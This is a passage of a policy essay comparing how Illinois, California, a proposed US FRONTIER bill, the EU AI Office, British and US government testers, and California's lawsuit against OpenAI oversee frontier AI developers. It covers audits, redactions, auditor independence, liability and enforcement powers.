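An Illinois audit starts from the developer's frontier AI framework, a public document that explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as security for unreleased models and the dangers of using models internally. It does not set a maximum level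 of risk for models.

Suppose a framework says the company will test whether each model can help people develop biological weapons and will release the model if two senior managers accept the results. If both managers accepted alarming results, the company would still have followed the framework. The auditor could criticise the procedure when assessing the company's internal controls, but might have no violation to report.

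Checking whether a developer has kept its promises is still useful. OpenAI's framework was 17 months old when the company announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The Illinois law requires a review of the framework at least once a year, so an auditor would have to find out whether one had taken place. If a team had skipped a test that OpenAI promised in the framework, and the deviation was material, the auditor would have to describe it and the company's reasons for it. An Apollo assessor who heard about the skipped test in conversation at OpenAI might not be able to publish that information.

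Auditors may struggle to learn about decisions that nobody wrote down. The law entitles them to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which does not clearly include interviews, whereas the FRONTIER bill adds access to personnel and systems. Illinois protects safety staff who report a serious danger to state officials, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but auditors are not on the list, so an engineer would be safer telling the attorney general than telling an auditor.

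The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which must not depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, but the law does not define "financial interest". Owning shares would surely count. It is less clear whether Faculty, whose parent company runs a joint business with Anthropic, could audit Anthropic. Unlike the rules for US company auditors, the law also does not require senior auditors to rotate.

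The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and it sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information. The auditor gets no right to comment on the redactions, whereas METR's agreement with Anthropic lets METR dispute redactions in public.

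DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The attorney general could probably obtain it in a lawsuit, but might need the redacted passages to find a reason to sue. The law also exempts unredacted audit reports in officials' possession from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected some of them to reach the state. Requiring developers to send the full report to the attorney general would give the state access without revealing anything to competitors.

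Legislators may see more than the public does, but officials decide how much. The attorney general and the emergency management agency can pass individual reports of critical safety incidents to the legislature after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, but they do not have to. From 2029 the agency must send legislators an annual report, with information about incidents anonymised and combined. Legislators could learn from it, for example, that there had been twelve incidents, but not that one company had been responsible for eleven.

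The fines are also small. For the smallest company the law covers, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can seek these fines. The emergency management agency can separately charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or correct a yearly statement of its ownership and contact details. The law gives injured people no new right to sue the developer or a careless auditor. The main penalty for a company may be the embarrassment of publishing a bad report, which is a good reason to keep redactions narrow.

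### California's rules for auditors

California regulates auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" audit must be registered with the state starting in 2029. A covered audit checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A study of how a model behaves would probably fall outside that definition, so evaluators such as METR may not have to register for much of their work.

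Registered auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a major role at the company in the matters under audit. Nobody working on an audit may negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. METR's November study of Anthropic would probably have broken this rule if it had been a covered audit, because one evaluator was discussing a job there.

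An earlier draft of AB 1405 also barred auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months after an audit. Legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor can apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. The hope of a job could still influence the auditor's report, a problem the waiting period would have addressed.

Any member of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the state. But only the audited company receives the audit report, and it is unlikely to complain about one that is too lenient. The auditor's own employees are better placed to notice misconduct, and AB 1405 forbids auditors from silencing or punishing staff who report violations to the state.

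One version of SB 813 would have given the developer of a certified model a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version would have required courts to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

This is fairer to people a model injures, and it makes a lenient verifier's certificate less valuable. But it also gives developers less reason to volunteer for audits. A developer that expects a bad result can skip the audit, unless insurers or customers start to demand one.

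### A verifier who decides what is safe enough

Under the FRONTIER bill, licensed verifiers would judge whether a developer's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. This would be much harder than checking whether the developer kept its promises.

Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits, and thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will use it in an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000. US agencies often value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules, which would make the expected loss about $13 billion. The model would pass because its expected benefits are larger than that loss. But by approving it, an unelected verifier would overrule the many people who would reject a 1% chance of such an attack whatever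 the benefits.

The bill does not prescribe this calculation, and the Commerce Department could set minimum requirements for assessments. But Congress would do better to decide for itself how much risk of mass death is acceptable. Verifiers could then focus on estimating the risk, which is the part that requires expertise and access to the evidence.

A developer would find it hard to suppress a verifier's report. At least every six months, the verifier would send it to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The verifier would also have to report within seven days if an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Press reports on METR's agreement with Anthropic mention no such duty to warn.

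The Secretary could then suspend development or use of the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says an order based on a preliminary finding would expire after 45 days, and the company could challenge it at a hearing and then in court. A suspension would protect the public sooner than a published report could, and the government would have to justify it to a judge if the company went to court.

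The bill also provides a way to settle disputes over redactions. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who have signed up to receive the reports, could object that a redaction was too broad. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could read the full report and would have 30 days to decide. The verifier could not request this review, even though it would know better than anyone what was missing.

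A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But it would be immune from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

There is a reasonable case for giving verifiers some legal protection, since few organisations would accept unlimited liability for a disaster that a client's model caused. Cardozo had a similar worry about accountants. Capping damages and requiring verifiers to carry insurance could keep them in business and still leave victims with some compensation.

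The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. The Office of Rep. Trahan cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such state laws. Representative Scott Peters praised uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in an announcement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. One demanding audit would be better than several overlapping ones.

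However, much would then depend on the Commerce Department, whose head the president can dismiss. An administration that wanted faster AI development could license lenient verifiers and never issue an emergency order. State attorneys general could still sue developers for fines, which would make enforcement less dependent on the president, but they could do little about a lenient verifier.

### What the European Commission can see

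In the European Union, officials can examine the evidence themselves. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, and further duties on those that supply the most capable models. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. A company that does not sign must still satisfy the European Commission's AI Office.

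Developers that follow the Code's safety chapter send the AI Office two main documents, their safety framework and a report on each model. The report covers the model's risks, the tests and safeguards, and the reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. It is normally due by the time the model goes on the EU market. Officials receive both documents unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. Developers must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the type of harm.

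The Code generally expects developers to have independent evaluators test these models too. A developer does not need them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. Evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could apply often.

The public sees at most summaries of the two documents, which developers publish only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks. Developers can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Officials will have read the missing passages, but the Code does not require them to say whether those passages mattered. The AI Office could add its own redaction statement to each summary, as METR does, without revealing the omitted information.

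Officials must legally keep what they read confidential. The AI Act protects trade secrets, including source code, and the EU's founding treaties forbid staff to reveal professional secrets even after they leave. An official alarmed by a report can raise it with superiors, and the Commission can act on it, but the official normally could not take it to a journalist.

The AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission gained most of its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, request access to source code, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

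A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion. Anthropic faced no comparable penalty for a wrong answer when METR asked it to confirm facts for METR's 2025 review.

These powers have an important gap because the AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market and largely exempts research before that point. The Commission might therefore have had trouble demanding to examine the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face break-in. Illinois, by contrast, expressly requires developers to assess the risks of using models internally.

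The AI Office is also not independent of politics. It belongs to the Commission, which negotiates trade with the United States and wants to attract investment in AI. The elected European Parliament approves the commissioners and can dismiss them all by a two-thirds vote. This gives citizens an indirect say, but Parliament is unlikely to dismiss the whole Commission over a dispute about one model.

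EU citizens can ask for the Commission's documents. The Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Someone who is refused can complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court. Even if most requests fail, outsiders can ask a judge to decide whether the secrecy is justified, which they can't do when a company redacts a voluntary report.

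### Government testers in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, get access to models by agreement with developers. The US center signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Later that year, the two jointly tested new models from both companies before release. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons that a nonprofit cannot obtain, and they do not need donations. But like METR, they have to stay on good enough terms with developers to keep getting access.

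The British institute also depends on the United States government for early access to new models. The United States blocked that access and lifted the block only in October 2026. A British minister could explain to Parliament why the institute had not tested a model, but could not order an American company to provide it. Testing a model after release is still worthwhile, though users already have access to any dangerous ability by then.

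Governments can also change what their testers look for. Both institutes had "safety" in their names until 2025, when British ministers and US officials renamed them to reflect new priorities. Voters may well want their government to focus on national security or on helping industry. But an institute that answers to ministers may find it awkward to publish a finding that undermines their policy, so it would help if its director could publish without their approval.

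The US government has kept its testing rules secret, and a lawsuit is seeking their release. Even people who cannot see the test results could learn from the rules which dangers the testers look for and how much evidence they require. Committees that monitor clinical trials write down their stopping rules in advance for much the same reason. Officials might have to withhold some details, such as questions about making pathogens, but it is hard to see why every rule should be secret.

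Under the US Freedom of Information Act, an agency that refuses to release a document must rely on one of nine exemptions, including those for classified material and companies' confidential business information. A judge can read the document in private and order the agency to release all or part of it. Britain has a similar law, but it strongly protects information that a company supplied in confidence. In both countries, a request for the government's own rules is more likely to succeed than a request for a developer's test records.

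Committees in Parliament and Congress don't have to wait for a court before questioning the officials who run the institutes, and Congress can also subpoena documents. The committees would still face the problem Sagar described, because members need to know roughly what officials are hiding before they can ask a useful question about it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The 80 incidents in California's November 2026 lawsuit are allegations that OpenAI can contest in court. But the case shows how an official who legally represents the public differs from a reviewer whom a company invites.

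California's voters elect the attorney general every four years and can vote for someone else if they dislike the result. The office therefore has both authorisation and accountability in Pitkin's terms, whereas METR has neither from the public. The attorney general also has standing to enforce the conditions OpenAI accepted when it restructured.

A lawsuit can produce evidence that OpenAI excluded from its agreements with assessors. The attorney general can demand relevant documents, including Slack messages, and question executives and engineers under oath. If OpenAI refuses, a judge can order it to comply and penalise it if it still refuses. A confidentiality agreement does not excuse a witness from answering, so employees would not need the company's permission to describe what happened.

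These powers suit the questions about OpenAI's own conduct that the Hugging Face reviewers could not investigate. A court could hear testimony about who knew of the earlier warnings, who decided to resume testing, and whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee. Such testimony has already proved useful in Musk's lawsuit.

Courts do not make all this evidence public. Judges commonly limit who may see trade secrets that the two sides exchange, and documents that neither side files with the court usually stay private. California's rules presume that documents in the court record are open to the public. A judge can seal them only if an overriding interest justifies it, and must seal no more than necessary. Communications with lawyers generally remain confidential, even from the attorney general.

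California's public records law exempts the attorney general's investigative files, so it offers little help here. Elections give voters only a crude way to judge how well the office handled one case among thousands. An attorney general who hopes for higher office may prefer a case that attracts headlines to one about a duller but more serious risk. Lawsuits usually come after the damage and can take years, so they cannot replace people who examine a model before its release.

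If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, states could still enforce laws that apply to every business, such as fraud laws, but could not add new audit or reporting duties for frontier developers. An attorney general might therefore keep the power to sue after an incident but lose some of the state-mandated reports that could have revealed the danger earlier.

The case could also end in a settlement before a trial makes the evidence public. OpenAI might pay a fine and promise improvements without admitting anything, which would save both sides time and money. So that the public still learns what happened, the attorney general could insist that any settlement include a public account of the 80 incidents, with a judge deciding which details to leave out.
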